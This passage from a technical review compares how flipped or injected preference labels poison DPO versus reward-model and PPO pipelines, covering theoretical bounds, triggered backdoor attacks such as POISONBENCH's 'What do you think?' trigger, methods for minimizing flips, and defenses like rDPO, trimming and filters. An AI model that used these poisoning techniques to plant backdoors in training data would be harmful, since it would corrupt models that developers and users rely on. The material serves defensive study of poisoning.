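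The bounds are also too loose to predict a threshold for a language model. With the 42,537 harmlessness comparisons and 4,096 features (the width of Llama 2 7B), √(d/n) is 0.31, which exceeds √α until the poisoning rate α reaches 9.6%. Below that rate, the formula allows more damage from sampling error than from the attacker. If B, C and κ_target are all 1, the √α term alone allows a loss of about 23 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, although the rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 2.

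### Coverage for one policy or for every policy

The main difference between the two bounds is coverage. The coverage number κ is the largest ratio, over all combinations of features, of how much a combination varies among the responses a policy would write to how much it varies among those in the dataset. It is high when a policy's quality depends on something that hardly varies in the dataset.

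Suppose the dataset never pairs an answer that gives a drug dosage with one that doesn't. The labels then contain no information about whether people want dosages. This gap doesn't affect κ_target if the policy the developer hopes to match never gives dosages. But κ_all is the worst case over every policy the model could express, including those that give dosages, so it is often much larger than κ_target.

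If the other factors were equal, DPO's bound at 0.5% would match the reward-model bound at 5% when κ_all was ten times κ_target. That ratio is plausible, but it isn't enough to explain the popular comparison. Both formulas are upper bounds on damage, so a higher bound for DPO doesn't prove that an attacker can do more damage there. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO needs this kind of coverage, but they don't construct a set of flips that exploits the lack of it.

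The reward-model method in the analysis also differs from the pipelines in the experiments because it is deliberately pessimistic. It collects all the reward weights close enough to the estimate to be plausible. It scores each policy by its advantage over a reference policy under the least favorable of those weights, and chooses the policy with the highest score. A policy that relies on poorly covered responses gets a low score because some plausible reward function rates those responses poorly. The size of the plausible set depends on √α, so the developer has to assume a corruption rate α in advance.

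Ordinary PPO instead optimizes against a single estimate of the reward, so if bad labels have made an unfamiliar response look good, it will train the model to produce that response. The KL penalty limits this somewhat, but it penalizes distance from the reference model whether or not the reward is uncertain. The analyzed method has no KL penalty.

Zhou and colleagues also analyze a version of the reward-model route without pessimism. Its guarantee requires data that vary in every feature direction, so this version needs broad coverage too. *SquareχPO* (2025) presents a direct method, only slightly different from DPO, that achieves state-of-the-art guarantees against adversarial corruption of labels without a separate reward model.

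No experiment in the paper tests the coverage argument. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with DPO and a modified DPO on 1,697 synthetic comparisons about financial choices. They didn't run a reward-model pipeline.

### Forcing a chosen policy by adding comparisons

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) bound the number of comparisons an attacker must add to make training produce a policy close to a chosen target. They leave label flips to future work. They assume the attacker knows the clean data, the reference model and the training method. They also assume the attacker can write a pair of responses with any desired difference in features, which would be hard to do with real text.

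They assume linear rewards and log-linear policies, and they add a penalty to each training loss. For the reward model it is (λ/2)‖φ‖², where φ is the list of reward weights. For DPO it is (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², the penalty that Yang and colleagues also use. Write D for the distance between the target's weights and the reference model's weights θ₀, φ† for reward weights that make the target policy optimal, and s for the distance from the target that the attacker tolerates. With n clean comparisons and single-turn prompts, the main bounds are

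reward-model route: added comparisons ≤ (λ‖φ†‖² + 2n‖φ†‖) / 0.278

DPO: added comparisons ≥ λ(D − s)² / 0.278 − n

The reward-model bound is an upper bound on the number of labels an attacker needs, because it comes from a working attack. The DPO bound is a lower bound, so it rules out attacks that use fewer labels. There is also a working attack on DPO that, when s is small, uses at most about (nβ + λ) · E · (3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ₀‖) / 0.278 labels, where θ† is the target's weights and E is the distance between θ† and the weights that clean training would produce.

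The ratio of the lower bound for DPO to the upper bound for the reward model increases with D. Once it exceeds 1, an attacker provably needs to add more comparisons to steer DPO than to steer the reward-model pipeline. Contrary to the popular claim, Nika and colleagues conclude that the farther the target is from the reference model, the more strongly DPO tends to stay near the reference under attack, relative to the reward-model pipeline.

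A calculation shows why distance helps DPO here. At the end of training, the gradients of the comparisons and the penalty must balance. Multiplying both by the displacement θ − θ₀ gives λD² for the penalty and z/(1 + e^z) for each comparison, where z is the implicit-reward gap in favor of the label. Each comparison's term never exceeds 0.278, because a comparison with a small gap contributes little and one with a large gap has almost no gradient left. The dataset must therefore contain at least λD²/0.278 comparisons. Even if all n clean comparisons favor the target, the attacker must supply at least λD²/0.278 − n more.

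The same calculation for a reward model gives a bound of λ‖φ†‖²/0.278. If DPO and the reward model use the same features, φ† is β(θ† − θ₀), so its length is βD. With the same λ, the bound for DPO is then 1/β² times the bound for the reward model, or 100 times at β = 0.1.

For example, suppose there are no clean data, λ = 1, β = 0.1, D = 20 and the tolerance is negligible. An attacker needs about 1,440 comparisons to steer DPO but only about 15 to steer the reward-model route. If the developer lowers DPO's λ to 0.01, the two training problems become identical and about 15 comparisons are enough for either. DPO's advantage in this theorem therefore comes from its stronger penalty. The lower bound disappears when λ is zero, as in standard DPO.

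Clean data weaken the result further. With 42,537 clean comparisons and λ = 1, the DPO bound is positive only when D exceeds about 109. At β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that DPO needs more added comparisons than the reward-model route only when D reaches about 8,600. A policy that chooses one answer 99.98% of the time has log-odds of 8.47, which require a D of only about 4.2 when the features differ as much as the model allows. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is uninformative for nearby targets or large datasets. They argue that real targets are usually far away but report no experiments that show how far.

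In this work, terms that grow with the dataset size n appear only in the upper bounds, which describe attacks large enough to work. The lower bound for DPO falls as n rises, because it allows for clean data that already help the attacker. The bounds therefore do not show that an attacker must add a number of comparisons that grows linearly with the dataset, although Yang and colleagues later cited the work for that claim.

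### The cheapest set of flips

Kusaka and colleagues study attacks that only flip labels. They assume the attacker has the labeled dataset, and they bound how much their method can reduce the number of flips without changing the resulting reward model.

For example, if an attack flips two comparisons that each have the feature difference v, flipping one comparison with the difference 2v does the same job. To state the general problem, let δ list the changes that the original attack makes to the labels, and let Φ be a table with one column of feature differences for each comparison. The cheapest attack is the smallest list of changes ζ that satisfies

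Φζ = Φδ

while keeping every label between 0 and 1. Fractional labels are an idealization, equivalent to letting the attacker set the probability that annotators prefer a response. They turn the search into a convex optimization problem, which standard software can solve exactly.

The equation has one row for each of the d features and one unknown for each of the n comparisons. When n is much larger than d, the attacker has many ways to satisfy it. The bounds express this with Pδ, the part of δ that affects the reward model, which one obtains by projecting δ onto the space spanned by the rows of Φ:

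‖Pδ‖₂² / ‖Pδ‖_∞ ≤ cheapest attack ≤ ‖Pδ‖₁

The numerator on the left is the sum of the squared entries of Pδ, and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute value. The right side, the upper bound, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Pδ. It applies when changing the labels by Pδ would keep them all between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the upper bound uses a mixture of Pδ and δ, and it never exceeds the total label change in the original attack.

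Each extra feature adds an equation that the attacker must satisfy. Kusaka and colleagues prove that using a larger set of fixed features never reduces the minimum number of labels an attacker must flip, provided that the larger set can express everything the smaller one could. This protection may disappear when training also changes the features. In the worst case only one equation remains, although they consider that case too conservative for practical use.

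On synthetic data, the lower bound and ‖Pδ‖₁ differed by a factor of about three to four, and a reduction in the number of labels needed appeared once there were roughly five times as many comparisons as features. The harmlessness dataset has about ten comparisons for each of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 features, so an attacker could expect some reduction there.

Kusaka and colleagues then tried the method on language models trained with DPO for three epochs at β = 0.1. They began with RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, at a flip rate of 5%. They reduced the flips, treating the model's initial features as fixed, and rounded the results to ordinary labels. The table compares answer lengths with those of a model trained on clean labels.

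| Dataset and model | Flips saved | Longer answers, 5% flips | Longer answers, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| Anthropic, Phi-3.5-mini | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Anthropic, Llama 2 7B | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| Anthropic, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

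The Anthropic set here is the full collection of 160,800 comparisons, and PKU-SafeRLHF has 73,907. The method reduced the number of flips more on the larger dataset, as the theory predicts, but the attack also weakened there, losing half its effect on Phi-3.5-mini. Dropping the same number of RankPoison's flips at random might weaken the attack no more than the optimization did, but Kusaka and colleagues don't report that control. On a third dataset, with fewer training comparisons than features, the method didn't reduce the number of flips.

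These runs also show that RankPoison works against DPO. With 29.8% fewer flips, which lowers the flip rate to about 3.5%, Llama 2 7B still wrote much longer answers without any trigger. The earlier comparison had selected flips at 25% for DPO and RankPoison at 3% for PPO. Much of that difference is therefore probably due to the attacker's goal rather than the training method.

Kusaka and colleagues assume that direct preference optimization and reward-model pipelines reach the same optimum. The same flips therefore produce the same policy in both, so the bounds don't differ between them.

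### A minimum number of flips for DPO

Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound for an attacker who knows the features of a log-linear DPO policy and wants training to end at particular weights θ†:

number of flips ≥ (‖g†‖ − ε) / (2β)

Here g† is the gradient of the clean DPO loss at θ†, so its length measures how strongly the clean labels push the policy away from the attacker's target. The attacker has to cancel all of this gradient except a remainder of length ε. A smaller ε forces the trained weights closer to θ†. Each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, β times a feature difference. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so each shift has length at most 2β. The bound is the length the attacker has to cancel divided by 2β.

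In the earlier example of 100 comparisons, 70 of them favoring response A, the bound is exact if the features of A and B are 1 and −1. Suppose the attacker wants the policy to choose each response half the time. At that target, with β = 0.1, each label contributes a term of size 0.1 to the gradient, and labels favoring A and B have opposite signs, so the clean gradient has length 7 − 3 = 4. One flip changes the gradient by at most 0.2, so the bound is 4/0.2 = 20 flips, exactly the number that produces an even split. With β = 0.5, the gradient has length 20 and one flip changes it by at most 1, so the bound is still 20.

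If the features of A and B are only 0.5 apart, the gradient at β = 0.1 has length 1 and the bound drops to five flips, but the attacker still needs 20. The formula assumes that every flip produces the longest possible shift, and in this case the real shifts are a quarter of that length. It also ignores direction. In a model with many features, the shifts can partly cancel, or none of them may point the right way. Meeting the bound is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a successful attack.

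The bound also applies to only one set of target weights. An attacker who wants a model to comply with harmful requests would accept many different policies, and the one that needs the fewest flips could have a much smaller g† than the attacker's original target. To guarantee safety against a given number of flips, a developer would have to check every policy that counts as harmful.

The proof covers only DPO, but the same argument gives a corresponding minimum number of flips for changing a linear reward model. The gradient of the reward-model loss replaces g†, and 2 replaces 2β. In the example, the minimum is again 20 flips. This minimum does not apply to the policy trained against the reward model.

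### Which route each theorem favors

Of the four attackers, only the one who adds whole comparisons could introduce a trigger like those behind the quoted 0.5% and 5%.

| Result | What the attacker does | What the theorem proves | Route favored | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Sets the labels of a share α | Upper bounds on damage for both routes, with no proof that an attack reaches them | Reward model, if the method is pessimistic | Linear reward or log-linear policy; good coverage of one policy for the reward model, of all policies for DPO |
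| Nika and colleagues | Adds comparisons | A working attack on each route, and a minimum size for attacks on DPO | DPO, for distant targets | Attacker knows everything and can create any feature difference; both routes use the same λ |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Flips labels | Lower and upper bounds on the cheapest attack, the upper one from a working attack with fractional labels | Neither | Fixed features; exact optimization on both routes |
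| Yang and colleagues | Flips labels | A minimum number of flips for DPO, with no proof that this many is enough | Neither, since the proof covers only DPO | Log-linear policy; attacker knows the features and has one exact target |

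## Other preference losses and repaired versions of DPO under flipped labels

The theorems do not show that DPO itself causes its low figure. Researchers have tested whether changing the loss helps, using other losses that train directly on comparisons and versions of DPO designed to tolerate bad labels. Under a triggered attack, most of the other losses did almost as badly as DPO. The repaired versions helped against the kind of error they were designed for, but two of them made a targeted attack nearly four times as damaging.

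### Five losses under the same triggered attack

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of flipped labels. Fu, Sharma and colleagues used DPO to train 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They corrupted 5% of UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They chose comparisons whose two responses had similar overall scores but very different scores on one of these qualities, then labeled the response that was worse on that quality as preferred and added a trigger, "What do you think?", to the end of the prompt. An attacker could select these flips, about 3,100 in all, from the published scores without training a model.

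A public reward model scored the models' answers after one epoch of DPO. Attack success is the clean model's average score on the target quality minus the corrupted model's score when the trigger is present. On Llama 3 8B, the trigger cut helpfulness from about 64 to 16, while scores on ordinary prompts changed by less than a point. Across the 22 models, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points, but honesty fell by at most 12. Larger size did not protect models; in the Qwen2.5 family, the average loss over the four qualities rose from 16 points in the smallest model to 33 in the largest.

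To compare losses, Fu and colleagues switched to Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's comparisons. IPO, like DPO, measures how far training has raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO's loss keeps falling as this gap widens, whereas IPO penalizes the squared distance from a fixed target, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. SimPO drops the reference model, compares the average log-probability per token and requires the preferred response to lead by a margin. SLiC-HF also has no reference model. Its comparison term becomes zero once the preferred response leads by a set amount, and a second term trains the model to imitate that response. rDPO adjusts the DPO loss for an assumed rate of random flips.

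| Loss | Attack success, helpfulness | Attack success, harmlessness | Average | Change in helpfulness without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 12.32 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 | 8.93 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 9.04 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 | 8.54 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 21.36 |

Four of the five averages lie within 2.4 points of each other, and the figures have no error bars. Fu and colleagues single out rDPO as more vulnerable despite its design, but its average is slightly below DPO's, and it did worse than DPO only on helpfulness, by half a point.

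IPO's average is about a quarter lower than DPO's, but the last column shows that even without the trigger, the corrupted IPO model's helpfulness differed by 21 points from a clean IPO model's. The measure doesn't show whether helpfulness rose or fell. If it fell, the trigger itself accounted for only about 8 points of the 30-point drop, and IPO protected ordinary users less well than DPO did. Each loss is also compared with its own clean model, whose scores are not reported in the comparison, so a loss could show a smaller drop because its clean model was less helpful to begin with.

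Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less. The formulas support this for triggers. All the triggered labels agree, so DPO's best-fitting gap is infinite, while IPO's is 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting similar to β. At τ = 0.1, the log-odds on triggered prompts would move by 5 and stop. IPO has no such advantage against flips without a trigger. In the earlier example, where 70 of 100 comparisons favor response A, IPO's best-fitting log-odds are (2q − 1)/(2τ), where q is the share of labels for A. They reach zero when the labels split evenly, so 20 flips cancel the preference, as in DPO.

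DPO's loss is therefore not unusually weak among losses of this kind. These results can't show whether the weakness comes from training the policy directly on comparisons, because nobody trained a reward model on the same flipped labels.

Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relation between the poisoning rate and the attack's effect, for rates from 0.01% to 5%. They measured it in the other half of the benchmark, where GPT-4o-mini rewrote preferred responses to mention a target such as Tesla or Trump, so it doesn't show how the effect of flipped labels changes with the flip rate. The fit is also poor at high poisoning rates. At 3%, the fitted line for Llama 3 8B predicts Trump mentions in 189% of answers, but the true figure was about 86%.

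### Flips that follow a pattern

Honest annotators also mislabel comparisons, probably more often on some kinds of text than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated this with a small logistic model that used features such as response length to give each comparison a probability of being mislabeled. They flipped the comparisons with the highest probabilities, at rates from 10% to 40%, and trained for one epoch.

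They compared DPO and SimPO with four repairs. rDPO is one of them. cDPO, as *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) explains, trains the model to give each label a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1, where ε is the assumed error rate. ROPO reduces the influence of comparisons that look mislabeled. Their own method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability ε for each comparison while it trains the language model. If p is the probability that the model gives to the label, the loss is

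FA-DPO loss = −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

If the model gives a label a probability of 10%, DPO pushes toward that label at 90% of full strength. With an estimated flip probability of 0.3, FA-DPO pushes at about 11%. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, FA-DPO pushes toward the opposite label, in effect correcting the original.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B on HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses are easy to tell apart. The number before each slash is the percentage of clean test comparisons that the implicit reward ranks correctly. The number after it is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to the model's answers from before preference training.

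| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 99 / 87 | 94 / 34 | 84 / 30 | 59 / 27 |
| SimPO | 98 / 65 | 94 / 30 | 83 / 25 | 61 / 28 |
| cDPO | 99 / 88 | 93 / 57 | 83 / 62 | 61 / 49 |
| rDPO | 97 / 77 | 97 / 83 | 88 / 54 | 57 / 54 |
| ROPO | 99 / 71 | 93 / 81 | 83 / 54 | 62 / 49 |
| FA-DPO | 100 / 89 | 99 / 89 | 98 / 83 | 99 / 79 |

With 10% of labels flipped, DPO still ranked 94% of test comparisons correctly, but its win rate fell from 87% to 34%. A developer who checked only ranking accuracy would miss most of the damage. Win rates are erratic, though. On UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate fell from 67% to 56% as the flip rate rose to 20%, then recovered to 65% at 30%, even though ranking accuracy kept falling. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found a smoother decline. After two epochs, DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels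 fell from 50% to 46%, 42% and 35% as the share of flipped labels rose.

Most of the repairs barely helped larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B with 40% of labels flipped, DPO, cDPO and rDPO all had win rates of about 56%, and ROPO had 50%. Only FA-DPO did better, with 68.5%. On Mistral 7B, FA-DPO reached 59%, compared with 35% for DPO.

FA-DPO had an advantage in these tests because a logistic model produced the flips and FA-DPO used another logistic model to detect them. The second model used response length, one of the likely causes of the flips. After training on labels that were 40% wrong, FA-DPO ranked 99% of comparisons correctly, which means it had identified nearly all the flips. An attacker has no reason to follow a rule that the defender can learn so easily, and Xu and colleagues did not test FA-DPO against an attacker who chooses flips for their effect.

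*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a simpler repair that penalizes overconfidence, and also reports better results than DPO on noisy labels. Its tests, too, use unreliable preference data, which is easier to handle than an attack.

### Why a correction for random flips can fail against chosen ones

The assumption behind rDPO is that every label has the same independent chance ε of being wrong, and that the developer knows ε. Let z be the implicit-reward gap in favor of the label, and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) the ordinary DPO loss. Then

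rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over such random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. In the earlier example, ordinary DPO fits the share q of labels that favor A, whether or not they are correct, a result that *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives in general form. rDPO instead fits (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If 70 of 100 labels favor A and 10% flip at random, about 66 will favor A afterwards. The correction gives (0.66 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.70, the original share.

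Now suppose an attacker flips 25 labels from A to B, so that 45 favor A. A developer who knows that a quarter of the labels are false sets ε to 0.25, and rDPO fits (0.45 − 0.25)/0.50 = 0.40. The true share is 0.70, so the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.45. At β = 0.1, the policy gives answer A 1.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% under ordinary DPO. The formula discounts the labels for A as if some of them were false, when all the false labels favor B.

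The correction also increases the effect of each flip. In a log-linear policy, one flip shifts the rDPO gradient by 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much as it shifts the DPO gradient, or 2.5 times as much when ε is 0.3. Unflipped labels also have a larger effect, so random flips still cancel out, but flips that an attacker has chosen to add up in one direction do not.

A trigger creates a different problem, because all the labels on examples containing it agree. DPO's push toward a label fades as the model fits it, but Xu and colleagues show that rDPO adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push. With ε at 0.05, training therefore keeps pushing at 5.6% of full strength or more, however well the model has learned the trigger. cDPO stops pushing at a reward gap of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, but at β = 0.1 that is a change of 29 in the log-odds, far more than is needed for a backdoor to work.

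Yang and colleagues tested rDPO, set to the correct flip rate, in their experiment on log-linear policies with 30% of labels flipped. It cut the KL divergence from the clean policy to about a quarter of ordinary DPO's when the flips were random, but nearly quadrupled the divergence, to 1.079, when the flips were chosen to steer the policy in a particular direction.

Another repair, DR-DPO, did almost as badly, at 1.066. It gives less weight to comparisons that the model fits poorly, on the assumption that these are mislabeled. But after the model has trained on the attacker's flipped labels, the unflipped labels can be the ones it fits poorly.

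### Trimming and regularization

Yang and colleagues designed defenses against an attacker who can flip any K comparisons. The defenses use the constant gradient shift from the group's earlier theorem instead of trying to find the flips. Because the shift is constant, a developer can compute before training how much flipping each label would change the gradient, without knowing which labels are false.

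Hard trimming removes the K comparisons whose flips would have the largest effect. Soft trimming keeps them but reduces their weight, most for those with the largest effects. Regularization adds the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² from the earlier theorems and can accompany either kind of trimming.

For hard trimming, let N be the number of comparisons and δ the largest effect left after trimming. Whichever K or fewer labels the attacker flips, the average gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

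B + Kδ/(N − K)

B is the error from discarding honest data, and the other term covers the flips that remain. Dividing by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the trained weights can move, however long training runs. The proof requires training to stay within a distance R of the reference weights and K to be at least the true number of flips.

This guarantee doesn't prove that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. The general bound on B is (Kδ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K largest effects. But K flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most S/N, which is always smaller. Trimming gives a better limit on the gradient only when B is well below its general bound, meaning that the discarded comparisons would have trained the model in much the same way as those that remain. The general bound for soft trimming has the same weakness.

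Regularization increases the curvature by λ, which reduces how far the surviving flips can move the model, but it also adds up to λR to the gradient error. When λ is very large, the limit approaches R, and the attack has little effect mainly because the model learns very little.

In the main experiment, described earlier, the attacker flipped 48,000 of 160,000 labels. β was 1, and the trimming methods used the correct K. Each figure is again the KL divergence from the clean policy, so lower is better.

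| Method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips toward a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Hard trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Hard trimming, regularized | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft trimming, regularized | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

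Hard trimming did best when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. When the attacker instead flipped labels toward a chosen policy, trimming did worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with nearly 28,000 unflipped ones, so the share of flipped labels in the remaining data fell only from 30% to about 25%.

If a developer wrongly prepared for 48,000 flips and the data were clean, hard trimming would leave the trained policy 0.018 from the clean policy, and soft trimming would leave it 0.007 away. Regularization alone moved the policy 0.069 away, farther than 30% random flips moved ordinary DPO. Its results in the table are steady partly because this shift is present even without flips.

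This drawback matters more when the attack is small. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues used 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets and again steered the policy toward a chosen target. With 5% of labels flipped, the regularized methods ended up at least twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO on all three datasets. They had a clear advantage on all three only at 20% and 30%. K was also hard to choose. In an attack with 20% of labels flipped, the best setting for unregularized hard trimming was K = 0 in eight of nine runs, even when the researchers could consult the clean policy.

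The small neural policy from the same work gave similar results with 30% of labels flipped. The distance from the clean policy was 0.213 for ordinary DPO, 0.297 for hard trimming, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for the combination. Recomputing the effects during training lowered the combination's distance to 0.106.

None of these experiments included a trigger, and their smallest attack rate was 5%, ten times the 0.5% figure for DPO. Trimming would probably miss many triggered flips, because its score depends on how much the two responses differ, and adding a trigger string to their shared prompt does not necessarily make that difference large.

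### Filters that look for the corrupted comparisons

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to find and remove triggered flips with methods from image classification. They corrupted 5% of the harmlessness comparisons.

A spectral filter finds the direction in which the model's internal representations vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Corrupted examples tend to stand out this way in image classifiers, but they did not in either of the last two layers of Mistral 7B. Grouping comparisons by their gradients in Llama 2 7B also failed, because the only groups that consisted mostly of corrupted comparisons had one to five members, and removing them would have made almost no difference.

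The team also tried removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss, because they expected false labels to be hard to fit. This missed most of the corrupted comparisons, whether the attacker chose them at random, by DPO score or by gradient. A trigger makes false labels easy to fit, so they may not have a high loss by the end of training. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss worked better. It caught 60% of the flips chosen by DPO score but still missed most of those chosen at random or by gradient.

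Catching 60% of the flips would not have been enough. If the filter removed a tenth of the data, about 850 corrupted comparisons would remain, or 2.2% of what was left, and selected flips at a rate of 1% had already given Mistral a strong backdoor. If an attack used only 212 flips, catching 60% would leave about 85. That might be too few for a backdoor, but the team didn't test the filter against an attack that small.

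Filters have done better with ordinary noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) describes several as effective, including one that compares how improbable each response is under the model, and cites PrefCleanBench, a benchmark for such methods.

Fu and colleagues weakened a triggered attack with a filter that kept only the tenth of UltraFeedback that scored highest for instruction-following. The loss of helpfulness when the trigger was present fell from 48 points to 8 on Llama 3 8B and from 50 to 6 on Qwen1.5 14B. Screening the finished answers with a safety classifier made almost no difference, probably because an unhelpful answer isn't unsafe.

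The filter may have detected the flips, since the attacker had promoted poor responses. But it also discarded 90% of the data. In a random tenth of the data, triggered comparisons would still make up 5%, but there would be only about 310 of them, and one epoch would have a tenth as many training steps. If the number of triggered comparisons matters more than their share, some of the improvement came from training on less data. Training on a random tenth would show how much.

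### Repaired DPO against a reward-model pipeline

No published repair has made DPO as resistant to these attacks as a reward-model pipeline in a direct test. The studies by Fu, Xu and Yang and their respective colleagues all compare DPO with other direct methods, not with PPO. The indirect evidence isn't encouraging. IPO, the most resistant of the five losses, reduced attack success by only a quarter, far too little to close the gap that Sanderson and colleagues measured between DPO and PPO. The instruction-following filter reduced attack success by more than 80%, but the filter changes the data, not the loss, so a developer could also use it before training a reward model.

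The two earlier comparisons of DPO and PPO under random flips, by Pathmanathan and colleagues and by Sanderson and colleagues, disagree. Both used triggers, so neither shows whether DPO or PPO is less affected by careless annotation.

A test of DPO and PPO without triggers should compare how much each method loses relative to its own result on clean data, because the two can differ before any labels are flipped. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models with both methods on the same comparisons, and PPO did better on every dataset, with some of its largest gains in safety. If PPO still scored higher after 20% of the labels were flipped, that could reflect its existing lead rather than greater resistance to flipped labels.

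*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that the second stage, policy optimization, amplifies ordinary label noise. Reward models memorize errors in the labels, and the policy then learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The paper estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's full dataset are already noisy. If so, 212 more random flips without a trigger would make no noticeable difference to either method.

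Many of the repairs would also work on a reward model. Xu and colleagues derive their loss for reward models before adapting it to DPO, and a reward model that is linear in fixed features has the same constant gradient shift that makes trimming possible. If a developer compared repaired DPO with an unrepaired reward-model pipeline, the result would reflect the repair as much as the training method.

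## Why the two pipelines might differ, tested against the evidence

Changing the loss gave DPO little protection against triggered flips. If reward-model pipelines really are harder to steer, the reason is probably the reward model or the way PPO trains the policy. The table lists the main experiments and the conditions that affect their thresholds. A dash under "Policy epochs" means the experiment trained no policy or the number is unclear.

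| Study | Pipeline | Trigger | Flips | Attacker's knowledge | Policy epochs | Measure | Lowest rate that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model alone | Yes | Random | None | – | Accuracy on triggered comparisons | 0.5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, PPO | Yes | Random | None | 1 | Harmfulness of answers | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model, PPO | Yes | Random | None | 2 | Harmfulness of answers | 3% |
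| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Random | None | 2 | Harmfulness of answers | 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Selected | Dataset, clean DPO model | 3 | Harmfulness of answers | 0.5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | DPO | No | Selected | Dataset, clean DPO model | – | Harmfulness of answers | 25% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Both | Yes | Random | None | 1 for PPO, 2 for DPO | Harmfulness of answers | 10%, the only rate tried |
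| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Random | None | 1 | Compliance with harmful requests | 1.5% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Reward model, PPO | Yes | Random | None | 1 | Compliance with harmful requests | None up to 5% |
| Fu and colleagues | DPO | Yes | Selected | Dataset with published scores | 1 | Loss of helpfulness | 5%, the only flip rate tried |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward model, PPO | No | Selected | Dataset, clean reward model | 1 | Answer length | 3% |
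| Kusaka and colleagues | DPO | No | Selected | Dataset, clean reward model, model features | 3 | Answer length | About 3.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model alone | No | Selected | Dataset, clean reward model or text features | – | Score of one target response | 0.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reward model, unnamed algorithm | No | Selected | Dataset, clean reward model or text features | – | Choice of one target response | 1% |

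### Which experiments can be compared

The two results in the popular comparison, 0.5% for DPO and 5% for PPO, also differ in how the attacker chose which labels to flip and in the number of training epochs, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the training method.

Sanderson and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They found a large gap between the two pipelines, but their PPO runs used LoRA and a stronger KL penalty.

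On Llama 2, random flips did not make DPO models easier to steer than PPO models. If anything, the PPO models were easier to steer, but Rando and Tramèr had also corrupted the supervised data, which may have contributed. Pathmanathan and colleagues found no difference between the methods at equal β, but only at a flip rate of 10%, which is high enough to corrupt models trained with either method.

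RankPoison, the attack that makes answers longer, allows another comparison. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 5% of labels flipped, it lengthened answers by 36% through PPO and by 29% through DPO on a Llama model of the same size. On Anthropic's data, it lengthened them by 30% through PPO and 108% through DPO, but the DPO experiment used a larger part of the collection and three epochs instead of one. An explanation for DPO's weakness must therefore account for a large gap in some experiments and little or none in others.

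### Coupling, smoothing and the KL penalty

Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute DPO's weakness against selected flips to its supervised training, in which each label acts directly on the language model. If that were the cause, a flip should change a DPO-trained model more than a reward model. But a flip changes the gradient in the same way for both, so there is no reason to expect this from the gradients. The results on Llama 2 7B suggest the opposite. With 212 random triggered flips, the reward model got most triggered comparisons wrong, while the DPO model's answers showed no clear change even after five epochs.

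Those two results are not quite comparable, because changing which of two given answers scores higher is easier than changing what a model writes. A closer comparison would measure how often DPO's implicit reward ranks two given answers correctly when the trigger is present, but Pathmanathan and colleagues don't report this.

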